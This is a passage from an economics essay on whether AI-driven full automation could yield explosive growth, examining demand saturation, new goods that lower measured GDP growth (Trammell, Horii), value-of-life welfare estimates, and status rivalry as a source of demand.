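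Economists often describe such a rise with a logistic curve, on which growth slows in proportion to how much of the market a product has filled. If a product's sales would grow 30% a year in an empty market, they grow 15% a year at half their maximum and 3% at nine-tenths. Such a product takes about 23 years to go from 1% of its maximum sales to nine-tenths. Yoshikawa and Ando (2015), in *Product Innovation and Economic Growth Part IV*, say that production of goods "always follows logistic growth", and conclude that growth in advanced economies will fall to zero without new goods. "Always" is too strong, since British use of light was still growing after two centuries of falling prices.

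If demand for each product saturates at the same level and new products arrive at a constant rate, the growth rate of physical output falls over time. With one new product a year, output grows by about 10% a year when there are ten products and by 1% when there are a hundred. Once there were 1,000 products, growth of 30% a year would require 300 new ones a year.

In Kunimune's model (*A Model of Economic Growth with Saturating Demand*, 2011), firms start to produce a new good only after people have all they want of every existing one. Growth therefore comes in cycles, as workers move from the saturated industries into the new one.

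### Buyers who are rich enough

Demand for a product can also stop growing because the remaining households cannot afford it. In the economist Kiminori Matsuyama's 2002 model, firms get better at making a good by producing it, so each group's purchases can lower the price enough for the next group to buy it.

Suppose a washing machine costs $1,800 to make at first, but producers learn to make it for $900 once ten households in a hundred have one, and for $450 once fifty do. If ten households can pay $2,000, forty can pay $1,000 and fifty can pay $500, everyone eventually gets a machine. If the middle forty can pay only $800, sales stop at ten. If all hundred can pay $1,000 and no more, nobody buys the first machine, so producers never learn to make it for less.

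In Matsuyama's model, firms improve as a by-product of selling, whereas in Foellmi and Zweimüller's *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (2006), they pay for research, and do so only if they expect enough demand for the result. Households satisfy their wants in order of priority. Each household buys either one unit of a good or none, and the jth good in that order is worth j^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is ½, the hundredth good is worth a tenth as much as the first, and the ten-thousandth a hundredth as much.

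Total utility has no ceiling, even though each want on this list does. With γ at ½, quadrupling the number of goods roughly doubles utility. This result depends on how quickly the value of new goods declines. If γ were 2, all the goods after the hundredth, however many there were, would together be worth only 1% as much as the first, so people would approach a fixed ceiling even as invention continued. Foellmi and Zweimüller keep γ below 1 because their model needs it for steady growth, so the model provides no evidence on whether real inventions hold their value that well.

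In Foellmi and Zweimüller's model, rich households buy a new good first and the poor follow as their incomes grow. Redistribution from rich to poor lowers the price the rich will pay for the good when it is new, but lets the poor afford it sooner. The inventor's loss comes before the gain, and at an interest rate of 5%, $100 of profit in 20 years is worth only $38 today. Foellmi and Zweimüller therefore find that redistribution to the poor reduces invention. In a later paper, *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth* (2014), they show that it instead speeds up growth if inventors are only slightly more productive than traditional producers, which limits how much they can charge the rich.

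Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026), in *The Innovation Engel Curve*, also find that inequality slows growth, but for a reason closer to satiation. In their model, households can get all they want of each mass-market good, and the richest already have. The richest spend any extra income on exclusive goods, which they always want more of. Firms invent only new mass-market goods, so invention becomes less profitable when the rich gain at the expense of everyone else.

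The evidence for this in the slides comes from 2.1 billion transactions by about 600,000 American households between 2015 and 2019, matched to the patents of the firms that sold to them. Spending by the top 1% by income has 35% fewer patents behind it than other people's spending when patents are weighted by how often other patents cite them, and 22% fewer when they are weighted by market value. Carvalho and colleagues calculate that rising inequality explains 40%, or about 0.2 percentage points, of the fall in annual American growth from 2.13% in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s.

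The patent data are better evidence than the growth calculation, but restaurants and private schools can improve what they sell without patenting anything. The growth calculation assumes that a fixed number of artisans make all exclusive goods by hand, which rules out invention in that sector. Under full automation, machines could make many of these goods, and firms would have a reason to invent better ones.

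### Steady measured growth from a constant flow of new goods

Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that introducing one new product a year can keep measured GDP growing at a constant rate forever, even though each new product adds proportionally less to physical output.

His simplest example is an economy that invents one medicine per period. People buy one unit of a new medicine at a price of 2, then two units in the next period at a price of 1. After that it is free, and they use three units every period. At current prices, this period's output is worth 4, from one unit of the newest medicine at 2 and two units of the previous one at 1. Last period's output is worth only 1 at the same prices, because the one unit of its newest medicine is now priced at 1 and the rest is now free. Measured output therefore grows by 300% every period, although physical output rises by only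 three units each time.

GDP growth stays constant because spending keeps moving to the newer medicines, whose output is rising quickly, while the old ones stop counting. Horii's full model has the same three ingredients. New goods keep arriving, each becomes cheaper or better as it ages, and people spend little on very old ones. Long-run growth is then

g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

where β is the yearly rate at which a brand-new good improves and ε is the elasticity of substitution between goods. The last term, ψ, measures how well the improvement keeps up as the good ages. At a value of 1 it never slows. Horii illustrates the model with β at 4%, ψ at 0.9 and ε at 0.8, which gives growth of 2% a year. With these values, a good takes 250 years to slow from 4% improvement a year to 2%, so over any ordinary period it improves almost exponentially.

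The number of inventions per year does not appear in the formula. If researchers become 10% more productive, 10% more goods arrive each year in the long run, but growth rises only for a while before returning to its old rate, because the larger flow of new goods is eventually added to a proportionally larger stock. For measured growth to reach 30% a year with the same ψ and ε, new goods would have to improve by 60% a year at first and still by 30% a year after 17 years. Horii notes that research would affect long-run growth if it also made existing goods improve faster, which AI might well do.

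Welfare can behave differently from measured growth in this model. Utility rises by a fixed amount each year, but the utility each good can provide has a ceiling. With the same numbers, people within 200 years would therefore be better off than anyone could be today with unlimited money. In another version, people tire of old goods and prefer new ones, as they do with fashionable clothes, so GDP can grow forever while satisfaction stays the same. *Economic growth, business cycles and products variety*, an agent-based simulation, similarly finds that replacing old industries with new ones sustains growth better than adding to the variety of goods.

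### Estimating welfare from the value of life

To find out how much new goods have raised welfare, Trammell and Jones use what people will pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they value a life at $10 million. This figure rises if life gets better, and it also rises if people come to value an extra dollar less. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones again use the Euler equation:

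growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of life + impatience − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of an American life rose by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With impatience of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, reaching about seven times its 1940 level by 2024. If the value of life is instead assumed to rise in proportion to income, the estimated increase is fivefold. Both increases are much larger than the doubling that Trammell and Jones get by putting consumption growth into a fixed utility function.

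That comparison depends heavily on the utility function. The slides describe the function as bounded, but they plot the logarithm of consumption divided by $1,000, which has no ceiling. Bounded functions can give almost any answer. If the function has a curvature of 2 and assigns zero utility to living on $1,000 a year, 2% annual growth in consumption since 1940 would have raised utility by about 12%. With the curvature-2 function that fits Jones's value of life, utility would have risen about three and a half times, because that function puts the utility of Americans in 1940 barely above that of being dead.

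The gains are also very uneven over time.

| Period | Growth of the value of life | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

All of the increase came before 1980. By these estimates, lifetime utility then fell by about a fifth, during the decades when Americans got personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. The fall may come from combining two different sources. The figures up to 1980 come from applying one method to young men's wages, whereas the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million for people in general. Trammell worries in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that little can be learned from extending the series this way. But without the extension, the estimates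 don't cover the digital age, the period most relevant to AI.

The choice of interest rate matters even more. In the second estimate, Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the Treasury bill rate and get a fivefold increase. Adding nothing would give a twelvefold increase, adding two points a doubling, and adding three no increase. They report that with four points, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half. A low rate is reasonable for safe savings, but people also hold shares, which have returned much more. According to the slides, allowing for risk can make the estimated growth negative.

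The value of life could also have risen for reasons unrelated to living standards. Trammell suggests that people may have stopped believing in heaven, or may have come to see jobs such as coal mining as more dangerous than they once did. And if lifetime utility did rise fivefold, longer lives, cleaner air and greater political freedom would account for some of the increase.

Horii offers a thought experiment that is simpler and more convincing than any of these numbers. He asks whether readers would choose to live 200 years ago if they could have as much money as they liked. Anyone who would refuse because they would miss goods that did not exist then thinks that invention has raised the ceiling on wants. But past inventions met some very urgent needs, and later ones may matter less.

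### How quickly AI would have to invent

Trammell also gives a version of the additive formula that shows how much invention explosive growth would need. Suppose there are N equally useful goods and people divide their total consumption C equally among them. Utility is then N × u(C/N), and the value of an extra unit depends on C/N, the amount consumed of each good. If C and N both double, an extra unit is worth as much as before. The Euler equation becomes

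growth of consumption = growth of N + (r − p)/η

where r is the return on saving, p is impatience and η is the curvature of utility from each good. In the American data since 1940, the return was about 0.9%, impatience 1% and consumption growth 2%. With a curvature of 2, the range of distinct goods must have grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as consumption itself.

In the robot economy with a return of 50%, people whose utility has a constant curvature of 2 choose consumption growth of 24% a year even without new goods. If the range of goods grew by 6% a year, consumption growth would rise to 30%. That 6% is three times the past rate of invention, but it seems easily achievable if machines do the research.

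With exponential utility for each good, the second term in the equation shrinks toward zero as people get richer, and consumption eventually grows only as fast as the number of distinct goods. Growth of 30% a year would then require that number to double about every two and a half years. After 25 years, there would be about 700 times as many goods, and each new one would have to be as valuable as the original goods and different enough not to replace them.

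Whether firms would attempt so many inventions depends partly on who can buy them. Trammell and Jones take new goods as given, and Aoki and Yoshikawa emphasise the demand that new products create. In the models of Foellmi and Zweimüller, Carvalho and colleagues, and Horii, however, firms invent in response to the demand they expect. In Horii's model, for example, research is worthwhile only while the expected profit from a new good covers its cost. These models allow a vicious circle in which firms expect few buyers and so invent little, which leaves people with little to want. Carvalho and colleagues end by asking where demand for mass-market goods would come from if the gains from automation went to a few households.

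Cheap research would weaken this link. A product that costs $10 million to develop and earns $10 per sale needs a million buyers to cover that cost. If AI cuts the development cost to $10,000, the product needs only a thousand. Firms could then develop products for small groups of people with unusual tastes or rare diseases. But in one version of Foellmi and Zweimüller's model, firms can already make more goods than even the rich want to buy, and the latest inventor has to wait for customers. Making research cheaper would not shorten the wait unless incomes also grew faster.

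### Attention, learning and adoption

People's time is limited, so a new film or game largely competes with the old ones. Consistent with this, the surge in new apps since mid-2025 has not increased total app use. A model that adds a separate term for each app would therefore exaggerate how much the ceiling rises. Antibiotics are different because they take almost no time to use and can add decades to a life. AI would raise the ceiling most reliably through goods of this kind, such as treatments for ageing and chronic pain, or machines that do housework. Some of these would arrive more slowly than apps because researchers have to study a treatment's effects on people over several years.

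Other goods are worth little until people learn to use them. *New Demand Economics* (Wen, Yin and Wen, 2026) starts with the example of literacy, which makes a book valuable to someone even if the book's price and the person's income stay the same. In the paper's model, education shifts spending towards goods that educated people value more. Workers move into the industries that make these goods and get better at making them, so the goods become cheaper and people buy even more of them.

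If this feedback is strong enough, two economies with the same education and tastes can end up with very different spending patterns. Suppose people value basic and education-sensitive goods equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 3. Employing more people raises an industry's annual productivity growth by up to 2.5 percentage points, and the less productive industry closes 2% of the productivity gap each year. The economy can then settle with either 14% or 86% of spending on education-sensitive goods, depending on which industry started out more productive. A large enough rise in education removes the 14% outcome.

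Wen and colleagues do not estimate how strong the feedback is in practice. The two outcomes also require an elasticity above 1, and most estimates for broad groups of goods are lower. But with or without this feedback, if new goods take years of practice to enjoy, research that runs a hundred times faster will not create demand a hundred times faster.

AI could shorten some of that learning by teaching people, and it could make some of it unnecessary, for example by reading a book aloud and explaining it to someone who cannot read. But a person who wants to play the violin still has to practise.

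## How new goods can slow measured growth

Inventions that give people more to want can also lower measured growth. If people shift their spending to a new good whose output grows slowly, that good gains weight in real GDP and average growth falls, no matter how fast robots increase the output of everything else. Trammell argues that this could hold down GDP growth even under full automation, when no good depends on human work. Such an invention need not make anyone worse off, since people who preferred the old goods could keep buying only those.

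### A new good whose output stands still

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, works through an economy with two goods, in which everyone's utility is

U = ln(x₁) + x₂

An extra unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁ to utility, so its value falls as people have more, while an extra unit of good 2 always adds 1. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. In the year when people have one unit each, a new technology fully automates production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible.

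The two goods cost the same at first, and productivity in both grows by 30% a year. A second unit of good 1 would benefit people less than another unit of good 2, so they keep buying one unit of good 1 and spend the rest of their money on good 2. Measured growth is 30%. After 16 years (14 if growth compounds continuously, as Trammell assumes), the economy can make 67 units per person, and people choose one of good 1 and 66 of good 2.

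After that, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the output of good 1 doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much and its price halves. People therefore keep spending 1/67 of their money on good 1, and GDP grows by 1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% = 1.5% a year.

| Period | GDP growth with good 2 | GDP growth if nobody invents good 2 |
|---|---|---|
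| Before year 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 16 | 30% | 30% |
| After year 16 | 1.5% | 100% |

The people in the right-hand column are much worse off. In year 16 they have 67 units of good 1 and nothing else. They would have to double their output every year for another 89 years to be as well off as the people with good 2 already are.

Utility from good 1 has no ceiling in this example. If it had one, growth would fall toward zero. With 1 − 1/x₁ in place of ln(x₁), good 1's share of spending shrinks every year after year 16. Within ten years GDP growth is below 0.05%, although productivity in good 1 still doubles annually. Trammell guesses that today's goods have such a ceiling and that new goods have raised it many times.

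The assumption that good 2 never improves again is artificial. Trammell says the example still works if good 2's output eventually takes off, as long as people have by then become less eager for more of it and a third, slow-growing good has appeared. GDP would then never grow fast, even though the output of every good would at some point.

### Goods that become free one after another

Trammell's August 2026 essay turns this idea into a model with an endless series of goods, which he compares to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

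In the model, a quantity x of any good gives a utility of 1 − e^(−x), so the utility from each good can't exceed 1. Every good gets cheaper until it is free and unlimited, and a good that will be free in i years costs i per unit. People have just enough money to buy the goods that are less than a year from being free. They divide it so that the last unit of each good gives the same utility per dollar, which here means e^(−x) = i, or x = −ln(i).

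| Time until the good is free | Price | Quantity bought | Growth rate of quantity | Spending, relative to the average good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.75 | 0.29 | 463% | 0.86 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 1.39 | 289% | 1.39 |
| 5 weeks | 0.10 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 |
| 4 days | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 |

In every row, the growth rate multiplied by relative spending comes to 400%, so GDP grows by 400% a year. This growth rate never changes, because each year a different set of goods will be in the same positions.

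Spending on a good is its price times the quantity bought. When a good first goes on sale, it is expensive and people buy very little, so they spend little on it. As the price falls, they buy much more and spending rises. Once they have nearly all they want, the price falls faster than purchases rise, so they spend less on the good and more on newer ones. Its weight in GDP therefore shrinks, reaching zero by the time its output becomes infinite.

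In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described this rise and fall as a hump and cited Bessen's work on cotton, steel and cars as evidence. When asked how large the hump is across the economy, he had no figure, so we don't know how much of actual growth the pattern explains. He tentatively thinks the hump helps explain why growth in the richest economies has been so steady since growth came to depend mainly on new kinds of goods and less on population. Horii's model also has constant growth from a steady flow of new goods, though the goods don't become infinitely plentiful.

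The 400% figure assumes that a good takes one year to go from its first sale to being free. If it takes T years, growth is 400%/T a year, which is 2% if T is 200 and 30% if T is about 13. If robots made the whole process ten times faster, GDP would grow ten times faster. The model shows that explosive growth in each good need not make GDP growth accelerate, but it gives no reason to expect GDP growth to stay near today's rate.

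### Why newer goods might grow more slowly

New goods slow measured growth only if their output grows more slowly than that of older goods. Trammell imagines a world where output of food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and the nth good by 5/n%. Each invention makes people better off, but if invention stops at n goods, long-run GDP growth is only 5/n%, or 5% with food alone and 0.5% with ten goods.

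He offers two reasons why real inventions might have a similar effect. The first is that researchers divide their time among more products, so each product improves more slowly. In some growth models, this is why growth hasn't accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen enormously. The second is that firms often get better at making a good by making it, so they improve slowly at first, when the good is expensive and they make little of it. In the Epoch AI interview, he also suggested that future goods might take many production steps that have to happen in sequence, so extra robots could not shorten the process.

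The argument about researchers is weaker under full automation, because machines can do research and their number can grow every year. If the number of researchers doubles whenever the number of goods does, each good gets as much attention as before. The argument about sequential steps is harder to answer, but it applies only to some goods. Trammell accepts that many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than old goods such as musical performances. New goods like semiconductors would raise measured growth.

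### Real GDP depends on the order of events

Unless everyone has the same homothetic preferences, total growth between the same beginning and the same end can depend on what happened in between.

In the earlier example of food and string quartets, c units of either good give a person c/(1 + c) of utility. People start with one unit of each and end with 99 units of food and nine quartets. Chain-weighted real GDP rises 27-fold if food grows first but only 20-fold if quartets do, because each good's growth is weighted by its share of spending. Quartets take 96% of spending once food is plentiful but only half at the start, so their growth adds more to measured GDP when it comes second.

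Trammell's own case is more extreme. Food output grows by 5% a year, and after quartets are invented, their number grows by 1% a year. Food becomes less valuable relative to music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Trammell and Jones show that real GDP eventually becomes far higher in a world without quartets, even though people there have the same amount of food and no music. If the quartets then disappear, people end up exactly where they would have been if nobody had invented them, but GDP falls even further.

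The utility function c/(1 + c) gives an idea of how large the discrepancy can be:

| Stage | Food | Quartets | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Quartets arrive | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Food becomes plentiful | 99 | 1 | 12.2 |
| Quartets disappear | 99 | 0 | 0.13 |

People end with 11 times as much food as they had at the start, yet real GDP has fallen by 87%. If quartets had never existed, real GDP would have risen 11-fold. The disappearance of quartets lowered GDP much more than their arrival had raised it, because by the time they disappeared, food was so plentiful that almost all spending went on music.

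In the interview, Trammell imagined an alternative United States that matches the real one atom for atom in 1950 and in 2025, but gets the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that for any growth figure, some sequence of events between those dates would produce it, even with perfect measurement. He concluded that real GDP is "not a quantity". Ho objected that this was partly a choice of words, since physicists measure the work done on an object even though it also depends on the object's path.

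The problem is small for ordinary changes. If food in the first example had grown by only 10% and quartets by 5%, the order would have changed total growth by less than 0.01%. Real GDP can therefore be a good guide to a recession but still be misleading over a century of rapid automation.

It also explains why GDP seems so reliable. Even in the world where every invention lowers growth, countries with a higher GDP can afford more of the goods on sale, and GDP and living standards both rise over the decades. But these comparisons are between countries at the same time, or between different times on the same path, so they cannot show whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

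### How this differs from the usual complaint about GDP

Economists have long worried that GDP statistics miss some of the value of new products. If people would have paid $500 for the first unit of a new device and it goes on sale at $100, standard statistics miss the $400 difference. The problem is worst for software that is free from the start. Economists working on a measure called GDP-B try to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up such products.

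In Trammell's two-good example, growth falls to 1.5% even though every price and quantity is recorded correctly. Good 2 appears at exactly the price at which people are about to start buying it, so the first unit is worth no more to them than its price, and the statistics miss no gain from its arrival. Perfect data on the value of new products would solve the usual problem of missed gains, but spending would still move to slow-growing goods.

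He treats several other familiar criticisms the same way. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) mentions the well-known case of a man who marries his maid. She does the same housework as before, but GDP no longer includes it. Statisticians could in principle add housework, leisure or better weather to GDP by estimating what people would pay for them.

Measuring only once a year causes errors too. When good 1 doubles in Trammell's example, GDP growth is 1.5% if we use the first year's prices and 0.75% if we use the second year's. More frequent measurement would narrow that gap. But all these corrections improve the estimate of a single score for consumption, which exists only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences.

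### Is it just the Baumol effect?

In a comment on Trammell's forum post, the physicist Jess Riedel argued that the example is another instance of the Baumol effect. The slowdown depends on the shape of the utility function and can occur without automation or invention.

To show this, Riedel changed the example so that good 2 has always been available. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year in good 1 and 1% in good 2. For a long time people buy only good 1. Eventually they have so much of it that good 2 becomes worth buying, even though its relative price has kept rising. GDP growth then falls from 5% towards 1%. If AI had tripled both productivity growth rates just before this point, GDP growth would have jumped to 15% and then fallen towards 3%, below the 5% rate before AI.

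In this version, AI and the turn in demand coincide only by chance. People's preferences determine when demand turns, and Riedel sees little reason to expect productivity gains from AI to cause such turns more than earlier gains did. If that is right, the past is a reasonable guide, and a general speed-up in production should normally raise GDP growth.

Trammell was happy to call his example "basically Baumol", but he thinks it answers people who dismiss the Baumol argument because few goods need human labor. In his example, growth slows even though machines make everything.

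He also denied that the timing would be a coincidence. He agreed that if AI only replaced workers, factories and researchers with faster versions of themselves, history would be a good guide and GDP growth would reliably rise. But the technology that automates the production of old goods will probably also create new ones, which would change the direction of progress as well as its speed. The shift in demand could come at any point while the economy grows to many times its present size.

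Riedel replied that automation normally means producing more of something people could already make in small amounts. He was asked what could never exist without full automation, however long people had to make it, and could think only of contrived cases, such as human paintings of an otherwise automated economy. Trammell then changed the title of his post to mention new goods.

His argument doesn't require goods that would otherwise be impossible. It is enough if AI lets people buy something in 2050 that they would otherwise have had to wait centuries for. It is harder to know whether AI would speed up the invention of new goods more than their later production, and neither of them offers evidence on this. If AI sped up both equally, GDP growth would accelerate too, as in the model where goods become free. Trammell himself said he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost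 from automation, and noted that fast-growing new goods would add to that boost.

### Trammell's forecast

His 2026 forecast begins with the simple robot economy. If 30% of output goes into new robots and they can multiply 250,000-fold a year, as an octopus can, output grows by 7.5 million percent a year, about 2.5 million times today's rate. If everything is automated, he regards a growth rate six or seven orders of magnitude above today's as a natural central case.

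He has limited confidence in the calculation because it assumes homothetic preferences. He says he has "no idea" how people would choose between more goods and new ones after 25 years of 30% growth. Regulation and slow adoption could also hold growth back for two or three decades. He therefore gives a one-in-four chance that growth in even a fully automated economy would peak at less than ten times today's rate, and the same chance that it would peak at more than a trillion times today's rate. He counts a growth rate as the peak only if it lasts long enough for GDP to rise at least tenfold.

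Trammell also estimates about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, parts of government and human contact. Some of these would limit GDP only because people choose to spend money on them. If governments banned renting beaches, for example, that spending would go elsewhere and measured growth could take off again, although people would be worse off.

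The chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate is then

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

In the earlier Epoch AI interview, Trammell thought explosive growth was more likely than not within 50 years, with even odds of going well beyond the usual threshold.

Most of the probability of slower growth comes from goods in fixed supply. Slow growth despite full automation contributes only one-sixth, which includes delays from regulation as well as the effect of new goods. The estimate is also sensitive to the chance of a lasting bottleneck, which is Trammell's own judgement. Setting that chance at one in ten and leaving everything else unchanged gives odds of about two to one that growth exceeds ten times today's rate.

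### What to measure instead

An alternative to chain-weighting is to value every year's output at the prices of a single year. The total then depends only on what people produce, not on the order of events, but measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* points out that at 1984 prices, American output has grown by several orders of magnitude, and almost all of the growth is electronics. At 2024 prices, the electronics of the 1980s and 1990s are worth almost nothing and hardly affect growth.

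John Wentworth concluded in *What do GDP growth curves really mean* that real GDP mostly tracks goods that have not been "revolutionized". This is true if we value past output at recent prices. Electronics count for more under chain-weighting, which weights their growth by their share of spending at the time.

Wentworth suggested valuing today's output at 1960 prices to gauge how strange today's economy would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagreed, arguing that if somebody made caviar very cheap and built a car that ran on it, output at old prices might grow enormously without the world looking very different. Riedel gave transistors as a real example of this problem. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly a sextillion a year, which would be worth about a trillion trillion dollars at 1949 prices.

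Riedel also considered measuring growth by how many copies of today's basket of goods the economy could produce in future. This measure depends mainly on the good whose production improves most slowly, so it has the same weakness as chain-weighted GDP.

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP, and suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use would measure how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it. For living standards, he prefers an improved version of the method he developed with Jones, which combines interest rates with the value people place on their lives. He explains that this method needs only current-dollar figures, so it avoids the problem of adding up quantities of different goods, such as food and quartets. He is willing to use real GDP as a rough guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, on the assumption that people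 pay most attention to what they spend most on.

These measures don't directly show whether machines are taking over production. The Epoch AI interview discusses an indicator for that, capital's share of income, which should approach 100% as robots replace workers. Nordhaus used this and similar indicators to test whether an economic singularity was near and found no sign of one. Trammell later updated the figures and found them still flat. He warns that the indicators could respond late if AI transforms software long before it affects the rest of the economy.

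A more detailed version traces the money spent on a single product back through its suppliers. Suppose a café sells a coffee for $5, pays $1 in wages, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. If 60% of that $3 eventually goes to owners of capital, capital's share of the price is (1 + 1.80)/5, or 56%. A share of 100% would mean machines could keep making the product without any human work. Trammell found that the American figures had barely moved, and that the share for semiconductors had stayed at about 50%. But the semiconductor data come out only every five years, so a sudden change would be slow to show up in them.

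The choice of measure could have legal consequences. Trammell suggests that governments prepare policies that take effect only when an economic indicator crosses a threshold, such as a basic income that starts to grow once capital's share of income passes 80%. If the trigger were instead GDP growth of 30%, and spending kept moving to slow-growing new goods, robots could replace every worker without the policy taking effect.

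## Whether relative wants keep demand growing

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, distinguished between absolute needs, which people feel whatever anyone else has, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them puts them above others. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century. He thought this might be enough to satisfy absolute needs, meaning that people would rather put their remaining energy into things other than making money. But he wrote that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living.

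Keynes still concluded that humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years. He expected people to stop admiring the pursuit of wealth once society no longer depended on it, and to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". If that change never comes, rivalry could keep demand growing even after people have enough of everything they want for its own sake.

### From wanting more than others to producing more

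Thorstein Veblen had already argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that no general increase in wealth could satisfy this kind of want. If everyone accumulates goods to outdo everyone else, making them all richer leaves as many people behind as before. Fred Hirsch added in 1977 that an economy cannot increase the supply of many things that confer status, such as works of art, access to the countryside and leadership jobs. In Robert Frank's 1985 model, people care about how their consumption of certain goods ranks against other people's. They all buy more of these goods to move up, and end up with too many of them and too few of everything else.

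Imas argues that demand would not collapse as it does in his island parable, because rivalry is insatiable. People who have all the automated goods they want would keep moving their spending towards things that give them status, a shift he calls a "release valve". He accepts that limited time and other scarce resources could still set a ceiling.

Moving money from one good to another doesn't necessarily increase production. For rivalry to cause explosive growth, people's standing has to depend on how much they have of something machines can make, and they have to respond to other people's purchases by buying more themselves. Many contests fail the first condition because winning depends on something machines can't make, such as a chess player's practice or a politician's votes.

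The second condition has better support. *Cardinal Sins?* cites considerable evidence that having richer neighbours makes people less happy, and research by Bertrand and Morse on how spending by the rich spreads to other households. House buyers also have a practical reason to keep up. If good schools are in expensive districts, a family that spends less on housing than others with similar incomes may have to send its children to a worse school.

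### Status goods that machines can make

Rivalry can make a big difference to the household with exponential utility, which otherwise adds only 0.24 units to its consumption each year. Suppose that, with the same 50% return and 2% impatience, the household also cares how its consumption compares with the average, C:

u = 1 − e^(−2c) + β ln(c/C)

Here β measures how much the household cares about the comparison. It cannot change C by itself, so an extra unit of consumption is worth

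2e^(−2c) + β/c

As consumption rises, the first term shrinks much faster than the second. Curvature therefore settles at 1, and consumption grows at the rate of return minus the rate of impatience, or 48% a year.

If all households are alike, however, each consumes the average, so the ratio c/C is always 1, its logarithm is zero, and nobody gets any satisfaction from the comparison. The table assumes that β is 0.01.

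| Years | Consumption without rivalry | Consumption with rivalry | Satisfaction with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 530 | 1.0000 |
| 30 | 8.2 | 64,000 | 1.0000 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 7.8 million | 1.0000 |

Between years 10 and 40, consumption rises more than a millionfold, but satisfaction rises by less than 0.0001. Real GDP also grows explosively, because people spend all their money on machine-made goods. No household has a reason to stop, because if it alone halved its consumption in year 20, it would lose about 0.007 units of satisfaction. If all households halved their consumption together, none would notice any difference.

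The rivalry in this example starts out weak, accounting for less than 4% of the value of an extra unit, and takes about eight years to account for half. If β were a hundred times smaller, the same explosion would come about ten years later. The explosion doesn't require the logarithm either. The satisfaction people get from being ahead could have a ceiling, as long as it depends on the ratio of their consumption to the average, because getting 1% ahead is then worth as much in a rich society as in a poor one.

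What people compare matters much more. Suppose they compare how satisfied they are, so that each household's utility is its own satisfaction plus β times the difference between its satisfaction and the average. An extra unit is then worth (1 + β) × 2e^(−2c), which falls at the same rate as without rivalry. Consumption again rises by 0.24 units a year, because goods improve a household's standing only by making it more satisfied. *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status* finds more generally that such comparisons leave the market outcome unchanged if they are not too intense.

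Even people who compare possessions may stop noticing the differences. A neighbour can easily see that one house has two more rooms than another, but probably not that one family consumes 530 units and another 540. If differences become harder to notice as consumption grows, β shrinks and growth slows. The example therefore depends on a visible contest that keeps using more output, such as one to build the tallest tower.

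*Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper and García-Peñalosa, 1998) models a race of this kind in which firms keep inventing status goods. Each person gains satisfaction for every member of their social circle who consumes less of the status good than they do, and loses it for every member who consumes more. Firms can raise the good's prestige by improving or advertising it. If a circle has ten people and each innovation raises the good's prestige by 1%, the model's formula implies that members spend 8% of their money on status goods after one innovation, 53% after ten and 94% after a hundred.

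In that model, people become worse off over time, whereas the households in the table stay close to their ceiling. The results differ because Cooper and García-Peñalosa assume a fixed number of workers, so making a status good means giving up an ordinary one. Research also shifts toward status goods until nobody is improving ordinary ones. Total output never grows, however intense the rivalry. With other utility functions, satisfaction could keep rising in the long run, though always more slowly than it should. Funk, in *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren of John Maynard Keynes*, similarly finds that insatiable needs can sustain growth but typically lead to the "wrong kind".

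Cooper and García-Peñalosa wanted to explain why people in rich countries reported being hardly any happier even though real incomes had more than tripled. The share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" had peaked in 1957. A status race would explain this, but so would people getting used to comfort. A survey that offers only three answers cannot record rising happiness forever. The estimates that Trammell and Jones derive from the value of life show large gains over much of the same period, so the happiness surveys are weak evidence that past growth was mostly a futile status race.

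### Status goods in fixed supply

Suppose people compete for natural beaches, paintings by old masters or places at the top of an organisation. Robots cannot make more of these, because an artificial beach is not a natural one and only one person can be first.

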